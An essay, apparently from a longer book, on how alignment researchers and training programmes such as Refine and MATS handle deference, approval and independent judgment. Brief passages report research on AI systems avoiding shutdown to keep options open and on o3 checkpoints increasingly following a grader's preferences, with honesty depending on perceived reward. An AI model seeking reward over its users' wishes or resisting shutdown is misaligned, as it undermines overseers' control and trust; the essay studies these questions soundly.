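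Neural network researchers were also more open to rivals' tests than Cyc's developers were, at least after 1986. They published their methods, and in 2012 they won a contest that other people had designed. But earlier, perceptrons had done badly under a hostile examination by Minsky and Papert, while Lenat had won a tournament even though its organisers had rewritten the rules to stop him. Cyc also had no accepted test of common sense to take in 1984, and pre-paradigmatic fields often lack accepted tests. Cycorp could still have let outsiders write questions for Cyc and publish the scores. When supporters of an idea refuse to have it tested, other people have less reason to rely on their confidence, though the idea may still be right.

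Both men revised their methods after failures but kept their central beliefs. Hinton moved from one training method to another in his publications between 1985 and 2012, while Lenat gave up on a program that was winning tournaments once he understood its limits. Lenat's predictions were more testable because he said how many rules and how much work Cyc would need. In a 1992 article, Hinton predicted only that artificial networks would converge on evolution's methods "sooner or later", which no result could contradict. An observer who trusted whichever man made the more precise forecasts would have backed Cyc. By 1994, Cyc had about four times as many entries as Lenat's minimum number of rules, though the two counts may not be strictly comparable. It still had not begun to teach itself, so that was a good time to ask Lenat what would change his mind.

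Another sign is whether people who don't depend on each other reach similar conclusions. In the 1970s, researchers in several European countries, Japan and the United States were developing neural networks, often for different reasons. If Hinton had quit, others would have continued, and a mistake by one group would not have ruined the others' work. Cyc depended much more on Lenat and one organisation. But symbolic AI as a whole had far more supporters than neural networks in the 1970s, and ARPA had helped to choose many of them, so counting researchers would have been misleading.

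For a long time, a failed bet on neural networks would also have cost less than a failed bet on Cyc. CIFAR's programme cost about $1 million a year, although this leaves out the salaries that universities were already paying. Cyc cost about $5 million in an average year and needed a large staff whose work had little use outside the project. A funder in 2004 could think a few more years of Hinton's work were worth paying for without believing he would succeed. Cyc's backers needed better evidence for each extra year, and after 1994 they should have asked for proof that it was starting to learn on its own.

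## What safety researchers say about starting out and seeking approval

Historians have had to use letters, journals and interviews to work out how people like Ashby and Rosenblatt came to trust their own ideas. Alignment researchers often write about this themselves, mostly on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI where many of them also publish research. Their memories are fresher than the Ratio Club members' were after fifty years. But their readers also help decide whose research gets attention, so the writers have reasons to be tactful.

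### A licence to try

In early 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was writing a Harry Potter story whose characters reason unusually well. In *Hero Licensing*, Yudkowsky (2017) imagines a sceptic called Pat Modesto questioning him about it that year. Pat asks how much good such stories usually do, and why this one should do more. A masked visitor from 2014 then reveals that it has become the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on its website. The younger Yudkowsky says he would have given an outcome at least that good about a 10 percent chance, while Pat thinks 0.1 percent would be generous.

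Yudkowsky suspects that people like Pat object to more than the odds of success. He argues that status is scarce, so people resent anyone who takes more than their share. Someone who announces an important project gains status just by being seen as a person who might succeed, and others feel this as a kind of theft even if the person has claimed no achievement. They therefore expect people to be somewhat important before they try anything important.

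Yudkowsky also describes "anxious underconfidence", a fear of failing that is out of proportion to the consequences of failing. One person he spoke to liked physics but chose to become a nurse instead of a physicist because nursing was certain to work out. Another wanted a job at a start-up but thought they might need three months of programming practice before interviewing. Yudkowsky suggested going to one interview first.

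The dialogue is persuasive partly because the story succeeded, and Yudkowsky wrote most of it in 2014, when he already knew that. If a thousand writers each believed they had a 10 percent chance of success but really had 0.1 percent, on average one would succeed, and that one could write the same dialogue. Yudkowsky's account of status is also second-hand, because he says he doesn't feel the emotion he is describing and had to infer it from how others behave.

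Cranks can also use this argument to avoid answering critics, by saying that the critics only want to protect the social order. Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected along these lines. One pointed out that a layperson can't tell a crackpot from a visionary by their arguments, since crackpots have plenty that a layperson can't refute. Another said he was annoyed by people collecting admiration in advance for things they would fail to do. He added that if every expert in a subject expects a project to fail, that is strong evidence that it will.

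Yudkowsky says people should explain why an idea is wrong before they speculate about why anyone believes it. This rule offers some protection, because a crank who followed it would have to answer the critics before accusing them of guarding their status. His practical advice is safer still, because it tells people to try things when doing so takes little time or effort. The would-be founder could have learned a lot from one interview. An alignment theory may take years to test, so the advice helps least with the decision newcomers to the field find hardest.

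Yudkowsky didn't wait for permission to work on alignment, and he came up with several of the field's early research problems. His approach to solving them has been less successful. In 2023 Richard Ngo, who works on alignment and AI governance, wrote that MIRI's output had dropped significantly and that the organisation now seemed to consist of a handful of researchers pursuing their own interests.

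### Independent researchers and hobbyists

John Wentworth made independent research sound enviable. In 2021 he was 29, expected to earn about $90,000 that year, and spent roughly a day on each grant application. He was independent both in having no employer and in setting his own research agenda. He thought alignment suited people like him because a pre-paradigmatic field needs some researchers who aren't committed to the strategies of its senior figures.

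Independent researchers still have to persuade other people. Wentworth warned newcomers that they would spend much of their time explaining why they had chosen their problems and methods, as writers on optics did before Newton. He thought they mostly needed to explain the main obstacles to alignment, and how their work would address them, to get a grant. Many applicants apparently had no answer, and he guessed that a large majority of those with a clear one got funded. Judging applications this way opens funding to people without credentials, but it also favours people who write well.

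He also told readers that if existing strategies seemed wrong to them in a way that most people on the forum wouldn't notice, this was a very promising sign. Cranks also believe this about existing strategies. In reply, a 50-year-old independent researcher suggested that newcomers skim a range of research agendas and ask themselves which looked most promising. If the agendas all looked the same, the newcomer probably wasn't suited to working alone. This tests whether people have opinions, which is necessary, but not whether those opinions are good.

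Steven Byrnes replied that he had never aimed for anything major. In March 2019 he had just finished with one intense internet hobby and chose alignment as the next. He had a full-time job, children and no great qualifications, but he thought he could eventually write helpful comments on other people's posts. He wrote an introductory talk, because he finds it easier to study a subject when he has a use for it. Then he had some original ideas, which turned out to be bad. He blogged about different ones for about a year before applying to the Long-Term Future Fund, the grant-maker that Wentworth recommended. The fund turned him down but told him exactly what was missing. Somebody passed his application on, and a few months later another funder offered him money.

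Byrnes needed very little permission at the start because, like Ashby, he had a job doing something else. He could find out that his first ideas were bad without losing his income. He told readers with impostor syndrome not to let Wentworth scare them off, and Wentworth added a note to his advice citing Byrnes as proof that there were other ways in. Other alignment researchers were still recommending Byrnes's new essays years later.

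Wentworth's research has had a more mixed reception. Ngo's list of subjects that newcomers overrated included Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds would learn many of the same concepts. That is only one researcher's opinion, and Wentworth had warned that everybody in the field disagreed about what was worth reading.

### Pressure to have an inside view

In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), Neel Nanda recalls nearly giving up on the field because people kept telling him that he needed an inside view and shouldn't simply trust cleverer people. He was an anxious undergraduate with a safe alternative in finance, and he concluded that before he graduated he had to settle for himself whether AI safety mattered and which agenda was best. Many clever people disagreed about these questions, so he reasoned that most of them had to be wrong and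 that he was supposed to do better in a few months.

It helped that Nanda took a year out and did three internships, after which he could still have gone into finance. It also helped to hear from a researcher at OpenAI who had started without clear views himself and had formed them gradually through work. Nanda then joined Anthropic to study interpretability with Chris Olah. He wasn't sure it was the best choice, and a few months in he was still deferring to colleagues about parts of the case for it.

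People had meant the advice to form an inside view to make him more independent, but he took it as another standard to meet before he could start. He felt that working on something because clever people endorsed it was low-status. An inside view had in effect become a required qualification, and it was harder to get than a degree because nobody could tell him when he had earned it.

Ngo's advice to beginners soon included Nanda's guide to getting started in interpretability and his list of 200 open problems. By January 2025 Nanda was at Google DeepMind, according to the author list of Chughtai, Batson and colleagues (2025). He would have missed a lot by waiting for certainty. But he had degree-level mathematics, three good internships and several job offers, so his confidence that things work out gradually may not help someone who has none of these.

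### Four years of being careful

Alex Turner took risks to get into alignment. Partway through a PhD in Oregon, he decided he would rather be expelled than miss a summer internship in AI safety, and he found a new adviser who would let him work on the subject. *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (Turner, 2022) describes how the wish for approval affected nearly everything he did after that.

He didn't know what to work on and thought other people's feedback was a better guide than his own taste, so he sensibly set out to earn respect first. Before long he was worrying about upvotes, about winning arguments, and about a commenter tearing one of his posts apart. He wanted to know as much as Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, whom he admired. He studied topology and geometry partly because he felt he owed a debt until he had caught up with them.

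One reply, apparently from Shlegeris, was apologetic. The writer guessed that an hour of applied mathematics or computer science would have been more useful to him than an hour of physics or chemistry. He had studied so much science largely because he found it exciting, but Turner had thought that studying it was an entrance requirement.

Turner also read through what he called a status lens. If a respected person wrote something confusing, Turner assumed he had misunderstood it. His collaborator Quintin Pope replied that this pressure affects both what people think and what they are willing to say. Pope said that when a respected person seems to have made a simple mistake, others either decide that the person must be right or invent a more complicated mistake to attribute to them, to avoid insulting them.

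As an example of his new attitude, Turner described reading that dogs don't need to learn to salivate at the sight of food. He thought this was nonsense, and after eight minutes of searching he found an experiment in which puppies raised on milk did not salivate when they first saw bread or meat. A reader pointed out that dogs might still be born to salivate at anything they recognise as food, since these puppies didn't yet know that bread was food. Turner was right to check the claim, but he now dismissed textbooks almost as quickly as he used to trust them.

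Turner's biggest mistake was probably his choice of problems. In 2019 a fellow researcher, Daniel Filan, suggested that he write out a complete picture of the alignment problem. The suggestion made him uncomfortable, and he told himself that he should read more papers first. Meanwhile he proved theorems, which had clear boundaries and felt good to finish. His thesis has 281 of them. Two of his papers earned spotlights at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One showed that, in simple mathematical environments, for most possible goals, an agent does best by keeping its options open, which often includes not being switched off.

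By 2022 Turner thought he should have left this work much earlier. In October 2024 he wrote on his website, TurnTrout, that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper. It treats the reward a system receives in training as the system's goal. He had come to think this was a confusion, and he worried that the paper misled people about how trained systems would behave. The paper was legible work in the sense that its readers could judge the proofs, and they had approved of those. Checking whether a proof's assumptions describe a future AI is much harder.

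One reader disagreed that Turner had wasted his time. This reader had often referred DeepMind researchers to the power-seeking paper, because they took a formal conference paper more seriously than an informal essay. Turner's effort to make the paper defensible had made its argument acceptable to people he might not otherwise have reached. But if his later view is right, the paper also helped to spread a confused idea.

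### A bet at five percent

In 2022 Pope brought Turner a new approach to alignment. Pope was also a PhD student, and his official research applied language-processing techniques to biological data, according to a podcast interview (Filan, 2023). Pope had started from the question of why neuroscientists, who know something about the brain's reward circuits, don't stimulate their own. People end up caring about other things, even though evolution probably didn't prepare them for the option of stimulating their brains directly. If researchers understood how that happens, they might be able to make an AI care about the right things too.

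After a few days, Turner noticed that he expected Pope to be broadly right but wasn't letting himself think so, because he felt a properly sceptical person wouldn't believe that anyone had found a way to solve alignment. He put the chance that the idea was a direct and fairly short path to a solution at about 5 percent. He decided to publicise it anyway, though he expected with about 95 percent probability to end up looking a little silly. He thought his old self would have waited until he understood every part and called the delay prudence.

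Turner said the decision was right "on any calculation of benefits and harms", but he didn't publish one. His embarrassment was a small harm, and it fell on him alone. The larger harm was the possible waste of other people's time. Suppose publicity leads twenty researchers to spend three months each on the theory, and these five person-years are wasted if it is wrong. Suppose also that if it is right, early attention lets a field of 300 people find the right path a year sooner, saving 300 person-years. If p is the probability that the theory is right, publicity is worthwhile when 300p > 5(1 − p), or when p is above about 1.6 percent.

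With a 5 percent chance of success, the expected gain is 15 person-years and the expected loss is 4.75, so Turner was right to go ahead. At half a percent, the gain is 1.5 and the loss is nearly 5. The decision therefore depends on whether he could tell a 5 percent idea from a half-percent one a few days after hearing it from an enthusiastic friend, in a field where nobody has a record of such judgments to check against. Almost any new theory of alignment would pass this test if its supporters could choose the probability themselves.

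His request was easier to defend because it was small. He wanted more people to look at the theory, and a few months of study might well show whether it deserved years. His account is an unusually clear example of conviction despite low odds. It also shows how an ally can help, because Pope was much less well known than Turner, whose backing got people to consider the idea.

### What became of the theory

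Turner and Pope's shard theory holds that many small influences, called shards, shape the decisions of people and trained neural networks, which don't pursue one fixed goal. Different situations activate different shards. Someone who cares about a friend will probably care more actively when the friend is in the room, because the habit of caring formed in the friend's presence. If AI systems are like this, developers might not need to give them perfect goals, only to make the good influences strong enough.

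The bet succeeded in attracting attention. Other researchers wrote summaries and critiques, and Filan introduced Pope on his podcast as one of the leading people in a research community. But Turner stopped working on the theory at the end of 2022, after about ten months. He wrote on TurnTrout that he wanted to have a concrete effect while AI was moving quickly, and that he was emotionally tired of arguing on LessWrong. The researcher Andrew Critch had also persuaded him that such arguments achieved little. As Turner remembers it, Critch advised him to do something other people didn't know how to do, and to mention the theory when they asked how.

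In 2024 Turner still thought shard theory was broadly correct. He said he and Pope had barely reached its interesting parts because they had underestimated how hard the basic ideas would be to explain. He also wished he had called it a frame instead of a theory, and had stated his claims as separate propositions, which would have been easier to criticise.

He did roughly what Critch suggested. In January 2023 he was studying a small network that steered a mouse through a maze towards some cheese. He expected to find several goals inside it that depended on the situation, and he did. He also found that subtracting a pattern from the network's internal activity made the mouse ignore the cheese. After trying this on only a few mazes, he wrote down a 60 percent chance that the same technique would be a big deal for language models. The technique inspired dozens of papers, although he and a colleague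 at Google DeepMind later failed to raise Gemini's benchmark scores with it. Other researchers had already coined the term "steering vector" in 2022, so somebody would probably have developed the method without shard theory.

Opinions of shard theory itself are mixed. One alignment researcher thought most of its claims were at least roughly true, but almost none of the true ones were new. In a later forum discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one participant found it a good description of current language models but expected it to stop applying as systems became more intelligent. Another called it incomplete and thought that using it had so far probably led to more mistakes than progress. Only a few people took part, so these views don't settle the question.

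Turner's best-known claim from this period is that a trained system doesn't try to get reward. He argued that training strengthens whatever computations led to reward, and those may be directed at something else. Children, for example, come to value their friends long before they learn that brains have a reward system. In a later essay on TurnTrout, he stands by the claim but drops his argument that a system could hardly begin by seeking reward because it wouldn't know what reward was early in training. Language models have read about reward before that stage begins. For this and other reasons, he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

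Newer experiments give some reason to doubt that prediction. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the automatic grader preferred one style of code while OpenAI's leaders or the user preferred another. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more than earlier ones did. In a test where finishing a task meant breaking a promise, the late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

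This doesn't refute Turner. His claim was about models valuing approval for its own sake, and Højmark and colleagues can't tell whether this model does that or values approval as a means to something else. His own test for being wrong also requires a system that tries to interfere with the reward signal itself. Still, the model increasingly acted on what it thought would score well, and people who took the slogan as reassurance that this wouldn't happen should reconsider.

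Pope's idea has not been a short path to solving alignment. That doesn't make Turner's bet a mistake, since he gave it only a one-in-twenty chance of success. The name is still used at MATS, a research training programme where Turner mentors newcomers. MATS's *Team Shard* mostly advertises work on new techniques, but it tells applicants interested in theory that they might help to formalise shard theory.

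### When a beginner is confused

One reader of Turner's review thought he had been too hard on himself. The reader said PhD students ordinarily try to catch up with people who know more, try to seem credible and assume that they have misunderstood. Students defer a lot at first and less as they learn. Newcomers who treated these habits as mistakes and did the opposite from the start would get worse advice than Turner had.

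A made-up example shows why confusion about an expert's claims should usually lead a beginner to study and an experienced researcher to object. Suppose an expert makes 1,000 claims and 5 percent of them are wrong. A beginner is confused by 30 percent of the sound claims and 60 percent of the wrong ones. That gives 285 sound claims and 30 wrong ones, so the expert is to blame in only about 10 percent of the cases where the beginner is confused. An experienced researcher might be confused by 2 percent of the sound claims and 90 percent of the wrong ones. That gives 19 sound claims and 45 wrong ones, so the expert is to blame in about 70 percent of the cases.

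Nanda still recommends that beginners question anything that might be wrong. He estimates that the expert will be right 90 percent of the time, and the questioner will learn something, while in the other 10 percent the expert will have missed something. On this view, Turner's error was to keep quiet. He could have asked even while believing that he had probably misunderstood.

Nanda also doubts that an inside view is a good way to reach the truth. He can easily identify smarter people who have thought about a question for longer, and he would expect to do well by averaging their opinions. He values having an inside view mainly because he finds it hard to work on something he doesn't believe in, and because research involves many small decisions that someone else's conclusion can't guide. He compares forming a view on whether AI threatens humanity to writing a PhD thesis on a harder question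 than most, so he thinks newcomers should expect to act for years without their own view.

He uses another example to separate belief from effort. If ten good researchers all disagree, a newcomer with no better information should give each a 10 percent chance of being right. But spreading effort over all ten agendas would achieve little, so the newcomer should pick one researcher at random, adopt that person's way of thinking and get to work. The random choice matters because if every newcomer picked the most admired of the ten, the field would lose the variety of agendas that the example depends on.

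Nanda's guidance on whom to trust is to ask whether experts would find out if they were wrong. He defers readily to mathematicians, whose proofs either work or don't, and much less to moral philosophers. Alignment is a difficult case because experts on which agenda will matter in ten years seem closer to the philosophers. By this test, a beginner has good reason to defer to Olah about how to run an interpretability experiment, but less reason to do so about whether interpretability will make AI safe.

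Ngo's advice fits that distinction. He told people with little research experience to find the best mentor they could, and he thought most of the best mentors didn't work on alignment. Someone who learns research from a good biologist or physicist defers to them on methods without adopting their opinion of the alignment problem. He also told junior researchers to assume that purely conceptual work was useless until they turned it into code or theorems. This gives beginners quicker feedback, but, as with Turner's theorems, a person can get years of clear feedback on a question that doesn't matter much.

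### Deferring without noticing

In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, the researcher who writes as tsvibt tells newcomers to assume that they already defer on many important questions, though most who ask for advice don't see themselves as deferring. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI as broadly capable as people. He thinks people often go for years without questioning some assumption that determines what they study, and build a career on it in the meantime.

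He lists some symptoms of deference in *Tools for deferring gracefully*. A person may think of an idea and immediately think of who holds it. They may be unable to recall the arguments for something they consider obvious, or feel nervous about saying the opposite. They may also feel slightly smug when a newcomer questions the group's priorities, because they know the group will go on caring about the work they do. At workshops he watched many newcomers ask established researchers, including him, what was important and what they should work on. He says he never found a way to make them see that they were collecting a consensus to defer to.

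He also warns researchers to notice when they secretly hope an idea is good because it would bring them collaborators, recognition or perhaps funding. He tells them to attack such an idea at once, hard enough to change their own minds. He would like beginners to practise inventing complete proposals for safe AI and finding the fundamental reason each one fails, and to do this five or ten times as often as they otherwise would.

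tsvibt believes that the most important problems are usually illegible, so people who work on them get less funding, fewer jobs and less mentoring. He is frank about the price and tells readers that they may reasonably decide not to pay it. He thinks this is much better than taking a nearby job and pretending that it addresses the hard part. Wentworth had been much more cheerful about money, though he too told applicants to make their plans legible to whoever reviews the grant.

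If important work is hard to recognise, however, researchers can't judge an idea by other people's lack of interest, because deep and worthless ideas would both be ignored. So a crank can use this argument as a defence, just as they can use Yudkowsky's. The main safeguard that tsvibt offers is trying to break one's own proposals, but this depends on the same person who invented them. A harsh and competent friend would be a better safeguard. Tsvibt also advises readers to study Yudkowsky's technical writing on alignment and not very much else, which is too narrow for someone trying not to defer.

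The views of tsvibt on current research show how little the field agrees on. In the comments, he compares solving alignment to reaching the Moon from ancient Greece, and most recent alignment research to drawing nicer sketches of the Moon by eye. He compares the vectors Turner found in the maze to mixing random substances, which won't get anyone to the Moon but might one day lead to rocket fuel. Turner regards the same work as one of his clearest successes. The two could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether the work was progress. When a reader urged tsvibt to debate a more optimistic theorist, he said he was willing, but that his position was basically a guess about methods, so the two might struggle to find what they disagreed about.

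tsvibt and Nanda agree more about how to handle deference than they first appear to. Nanda tries to keep what he believed before considering other people's opinions separate from what he believes afterward, so that Bob doesn't count him as a second, independent vote for something he got from Alice. tsvibt gives almost the same advice, and suggests stating both probabilities. He thinks it respectable to say "I'm deferring to Carol, so argue with her", and objects mainly to people who defer while pretending not to. If researchers routinely said when they were deferring, they would remove one cause of information cascades, and a beginner could admit to having no inside view without feeling ashamed.

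Nanda and tsvibt still disagree about whether any existing agenda is likely to work. Newcomers who pick an agenda and work hard will help if one of Nanda's ten researchers is right. If none of them is, as tsvibt believes, those newcomers will help only by chance, and somebody needs to find a new agenda. Both accept that people start by deferring to others, but they disagree about whether people grow out of it. Nanda says his own views developed naturally. Turner's didn't change until his last spring as a student, and he thinks he could have changed them years earlier.

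### Memory, survival and the audience

Turner dates most of his realisations to the spring of 2022, when he had just become excited about Pope's theory, was about to finish his PhD and had a postdoctoral post waiting in Berkeley. Any of these could have made him braver. The reader who defended him pointed out that students become more confident, and have better reason to be, once they know they will get the degree. Turner believes he stopped seeking approval and then thought more clearly, but he may have stopped worrying about approval because he had received enough of it.

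Turner credits some of the change to reading Yudkowsky's fiction. He had spent years trying to be more like Yudkowsky, and learned partly from him to trust his own judgment. Turner thanked him for this in the comments, after a reply congratulating Turner on his progress. Another reader said the exchange sounded like a cult. That seems harsh, since people have to learn independence from somebody, but the exchange does make it hard to separate Turner's independence from his deference to Yudkowsky.

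The review also did well with the audience it describes. Turner admitted to caring too much about upvotes, and the forum's editors featured the post and had it recorded as a podcast. Readers there already admired people who caught themselves reasoning badly, so the confession was fairly safe. He may have been entirely sincere, but a researcher who had concluded that deferring was wise, or that the forum's opinion was worthless, would have found it harder to win the same approval. Turner later reached something like the second conclusion. When he launched TurnTrout, he said he no longer wanted to be on LessWrong because the site and parts of its community didn't meet his standards for discourse or truth-seeking, though he left the details for another time.

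The accounts also come almost entirely from people who stayed in the field. Turner gave up theory for experiments and Nanda gave up independent exploration for a company, but both stayed and did well. Someone who spent two years on their own research agenda, ran out of money and took a job outside the field has little reason to write about it and would have few readers. They might say that they deferred too much, or that they should have listened when others told them to stop.

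Turner's 60 percent forecast for steering vectors is more useful than a later explanation because he recorded it before anyone knew the answer. A few dozen such forecasts, including the failures, would show whether his confidence deserves trust. When choosing a project, researchers could also record their reasons and whose approval they hope for.

One person who replied to Wentworth had a bachelor's degree in AI, had just given notice at work and had enough savings to last about three years. They asked for the quickest way to find out whether they were cut out for alignment research. The 50-year-old researcher suggested skimming the agendas. It would be more informative than most of the advice to know what the person did next and whether they were glad of it three years later.

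## Training programmes that tried to produce independent researchers

People can find out whether they are suited to alignment research faster in a training programme than by working alone on three years' savings, and they also get money and company. The organisers know who took part, so they can count the people who later gave up, which readers of memoirs can't do. Three alignment programmes have tried very different designs. Refine paid five people to invent their own research agendas. MATS pairs newcomers with established researchers. AFFINE gave thirty people a month to think and didn't require them to produce anything by the end.

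| | Refine (2022) | MATS (2026) | AFFINE (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Researchers with radically different agendas | Researchers and founders who reduce risks from AI | People who can work on the foundations of alignment |
| Participants | Five, chosen for resourcefulness and unusual ideas | About 120 per cohort, ranked by mentors | Thirty, most with a technical background |
| Mentoring | One generalist | Specialists, at least an hour a week | Mainly other participants, with mentors on hand |
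| Length | Three months | 10 to 12 weeks, then 6 to 12 months for most | One month |
| Measure of success | New agendas | Jobs, publications and new organisations | How freely participants thought |
| Result | None out of five | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in AI safety or security | No measurement |

### Five people and no new agendas

Adam Shimi ran the Refine programme at Conjecture, an AI safety company, from August to October 2022. He explained its design in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). Most programmes relied on established researchers as mentors, and he thought newcomers absorbed their mentors' view of the problem so early that they struggled to explore very different ones. Newcomers who worked alone avoided this but got almost no feedback.

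Shimi's answer was a generalist mentor, himself, who had no approach of his own to promote and could criticise any. Participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how researchers think about alignment. For the next ten weeks, they proposed ideas and discussed with him each idea's assumptions and where it failed. They then either developed the idea or wrote it up and started another. Conjecture paid them a stipend and covered their travel and housing. Shimi chose participants first for resourcefulness, then for access to unusual ideas, and only then for an understanding of alignment.

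He worried that constant judgment would wear people down, so he planned to evaluate participants when he selected them and again after the programme, and in between only to help them. That was thoughtful, but participants still knew they would be judged later. Wentworth, Byrnes and three other established researchers had agreed to look at some of the work at the end, and participants would then need grants or jobs. Amabile's experiments suggest that expecting to be judged later can be enough to do harm.

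A few weeks after the programme ended, Shimi gave it zero out of five in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. A third was still building an agenda. The fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. The five had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all said the programme had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

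A good programme could easily get the same score through bad luck. Suppose each participant had a one-in-five chance of producing a radically different agenda, which would be remarkable after three months. All five would still fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The verdict also came very early. Ashby kept his journal for twelve years before he published anything on his theory of the brain.

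In a later forum discussion, one person called Shimi's measure a bit harsh, because even an excellent programme would rarely produce a new direction and its most common success would be a variation on an existing one. Another suggested asking established alignment thinkers whether participants seemed well on the way to promising new directions. This would be quicker, but it would let established researchers decide who had successfully departed from their own views.

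Shimi blamed the recruitment, the selection and the content. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) and for the rationalists who read LessWrong. Although nobody in the cohort was British or American, advertising there would never have brought in a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected harder for people who wanted to start on alignment at once, could cope with the strains of independent research, had their own ideas and could change their minds. Every participant needed to improve on at least one of these.

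He wished he had started the programme with a tour of existing research, exercises in explaining how a project would help, and a determined effort to find holes in current models of the problem. He had designed Refine partly to protect people from existing ways of seeing alignment, and had called it a mistake to think that newcomers must know all the earlier literature. A quick tour covers far less, and without one participants could hardly tell whether an idea was new. Still, his regret shows how hard it is to give people enough background to be useful without also giving them the field's assumptions.

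Shimi also came to doubt the aim, because training people to find new directions leaves the next generation to work out what solving alignment requires, and he had a plan for tackling that question himself. Conjecture did not run a second cohort of Refine. Shimi expected MATS and other programmes to cover most of what it had offered, except for reaching people with very different backgrounds.

### Apprenticeship at scale

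Newcomers to MATS work as apprentices on projects that established mentors choose or help to shape. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors, and its *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. By August 2026, MATS had 631 alumni. Of those who finished before 2026, 75 percent were working in AI safety or security. A tenth of alumni had co-founded AI safety start-ups.

These are good results for a programme that wants to bring people into the field, and in late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders to find out how to prepare them better. But the results are little evidence of independence, because someone who spends three years carrying out a mentor's ideas at a large laboratory counts as a success, while someone who rejects the field's main assumptions and develops an alternative in a physics department might not.

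Founders are probably the best evidence of independence in these figures. One alumnus told MATS that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". But a person can start an organisation to pursue an agenda they learned from a mentor, and only the founder could know what would have happened without the programme, though even they may not.

Fellows have very different amounts of choice over their projects. In MATS's summer 2026 programme, the mentors for one cybersecurity project set its direction and let the fellows decide how to carry it out. The agent foundations mentor planned to discuss his work and the fellows' interests with them, then settle on a topic by the second week. The largest group of mentors held a session where dozens of researchers pitched projects. Fellows could also pitch their own, and had about a week to try projects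 before stating their preferences. The researcher who had pitched a project then made the main decisions about its milestones. A participant in the summer 2023 programme noted in *Picking mentors for research programmes* that some mentors mostly wanted engineers to implement experiments for them.

A beginner given a completely free choice could easily spend all twelve weeks choosing. MATS expects independence to come later, in an extension of 6 to 12 months where fellows are expected to work with "high autonomy". About three-quarters of fellows continue into the extension. To get in, they need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers who don't know their names assess their work from the first phase. Because the mentor helps decide whether a fellow's funding continues, the mentor's criticism is never purely informational. MATS reduces this problem by giving every fellow a research manager.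 When it introduced such staff in the winter of 2022–23, it wanted fellows to have someone to tell about difficulties they would hide from a mentor.

Fellows still have to plan for work after the programme. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, over 60 percent told MATS that their publication record was an obstacle to their career. Of 18 participants MATS surveyed after the 2024 extension, six were doing independent research and three had no job five months later. "Independent" here meant only that they had no employer. The same review recommended "emphasizing legible outputs", which is sensible advice for people who may soon be unemployed, but it could also affect which problems they choose.

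### Learning a mentor's views without adopting them

In 2023, MATS listed excessive deference among the criticisms of programmes like itself. Critics feared that fellows would accept their mentors' assumptions unexamined and make the whole field less critical. MATS answered that it tells fellows to "download but don't defer", which means learning a mentor's model well enough to use it without necessarily believing it. A month into the in-person phase, each fellow had to write a plan explaining what danger their project addressed and how it would help. The seminars included opposing views, and the organisers tried to mix fellows with different mentors in housing and discussion groups. Several fellows had switched mentors when their interests diverged.

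One reader replied that newcomers often defer too little. If they learn mostly from one another, they pick up one another's mistakes, and the field fills with naive opinions. The reader wanted more mentors willing to teach, and thought that anyone who believes the field is making progress should expect beginners to defer to experienced people at first. An organiser agreed that ignoring experts was the first danger. MATS therefore chose people who could absorb a mentor's model, then pushed them to question it to avoid the second danger, a field in which nobody challenges existing approaches.

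That order seems right for learning methods. It is riskier for choosing an agenda, because by the time fellows have learned to question a mentor's assumptions, they may have a half-finished paper and a job application that depend on those assumptions. The most convincing part of MATS's answer is that several fellows switched mentors, since a fellow gives something up by switching, but "several" could mean three people or thirty. It would help to know how many fellows publicly disagree with one of their mentor's main assumptions two years later, and how many of those got the mentor's endorsement.

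Experts also influence which agendas fellows can choose from. For winter 2024–25, MATS expected to have 80 places, but its 87 prospective mentors wanted a total of 223 fellows. To choose among the mentors, it wanted experts with a range of perspectives to assess the quality of their research directions. A programme with limited places needs some way to choose, and a range of experts is better than one. But even a fellow who often argues with a mentor might never meet anyone whose agenda those experts thought hopeless.

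### Getting past the mentors

MATS accepts about 4 to 7 percent of applicants. It says the strongest have credible references and experience relevant to the stream they want (a group of projects under one or more mentors). For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS first used a general application and, for empirical work, followed it with tests of technical skill and research taste, the ability to tell which research is worth doing. Mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted. So an applicant whose idea interests none of the mentors is at a disadvantage, even if the idea is good.

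An unsigned web report, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), gives much more detail about the summer 2026 cohort. It reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.5 percent, which fits MATS's own figures. MATS also confirms that research taste, references and relevant experience count. The exact weights and correlations come only from the unsigned report, which is inconsistent in places. It puts the number of applicants who reached the mentors at about 600 in one part, and at 791 in empirical research alone in another.

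By its account, an AI model graded empirical applicants on research skills (half the score), technical skills (35 percent) and soft skills (15 percent). The research mark counted in full if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, but was multiplied by 0.85 if the experience was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. An applicant with equal marks on everything would therefore lose 7.5 percent of their total for adjacent experience and 20 percent for distant experience.

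*Are the composite weights right?*, another part of the same report, calls these discounts "essentially optimal", meaning that changing them would hardly improve the prediction of which applicants mentors ranked. If mentors prefer people who already work on their subject, a score that marks down everyone else will predict their choices well. That doesn't show that people from nearby subjects do better research, let alone more original research.

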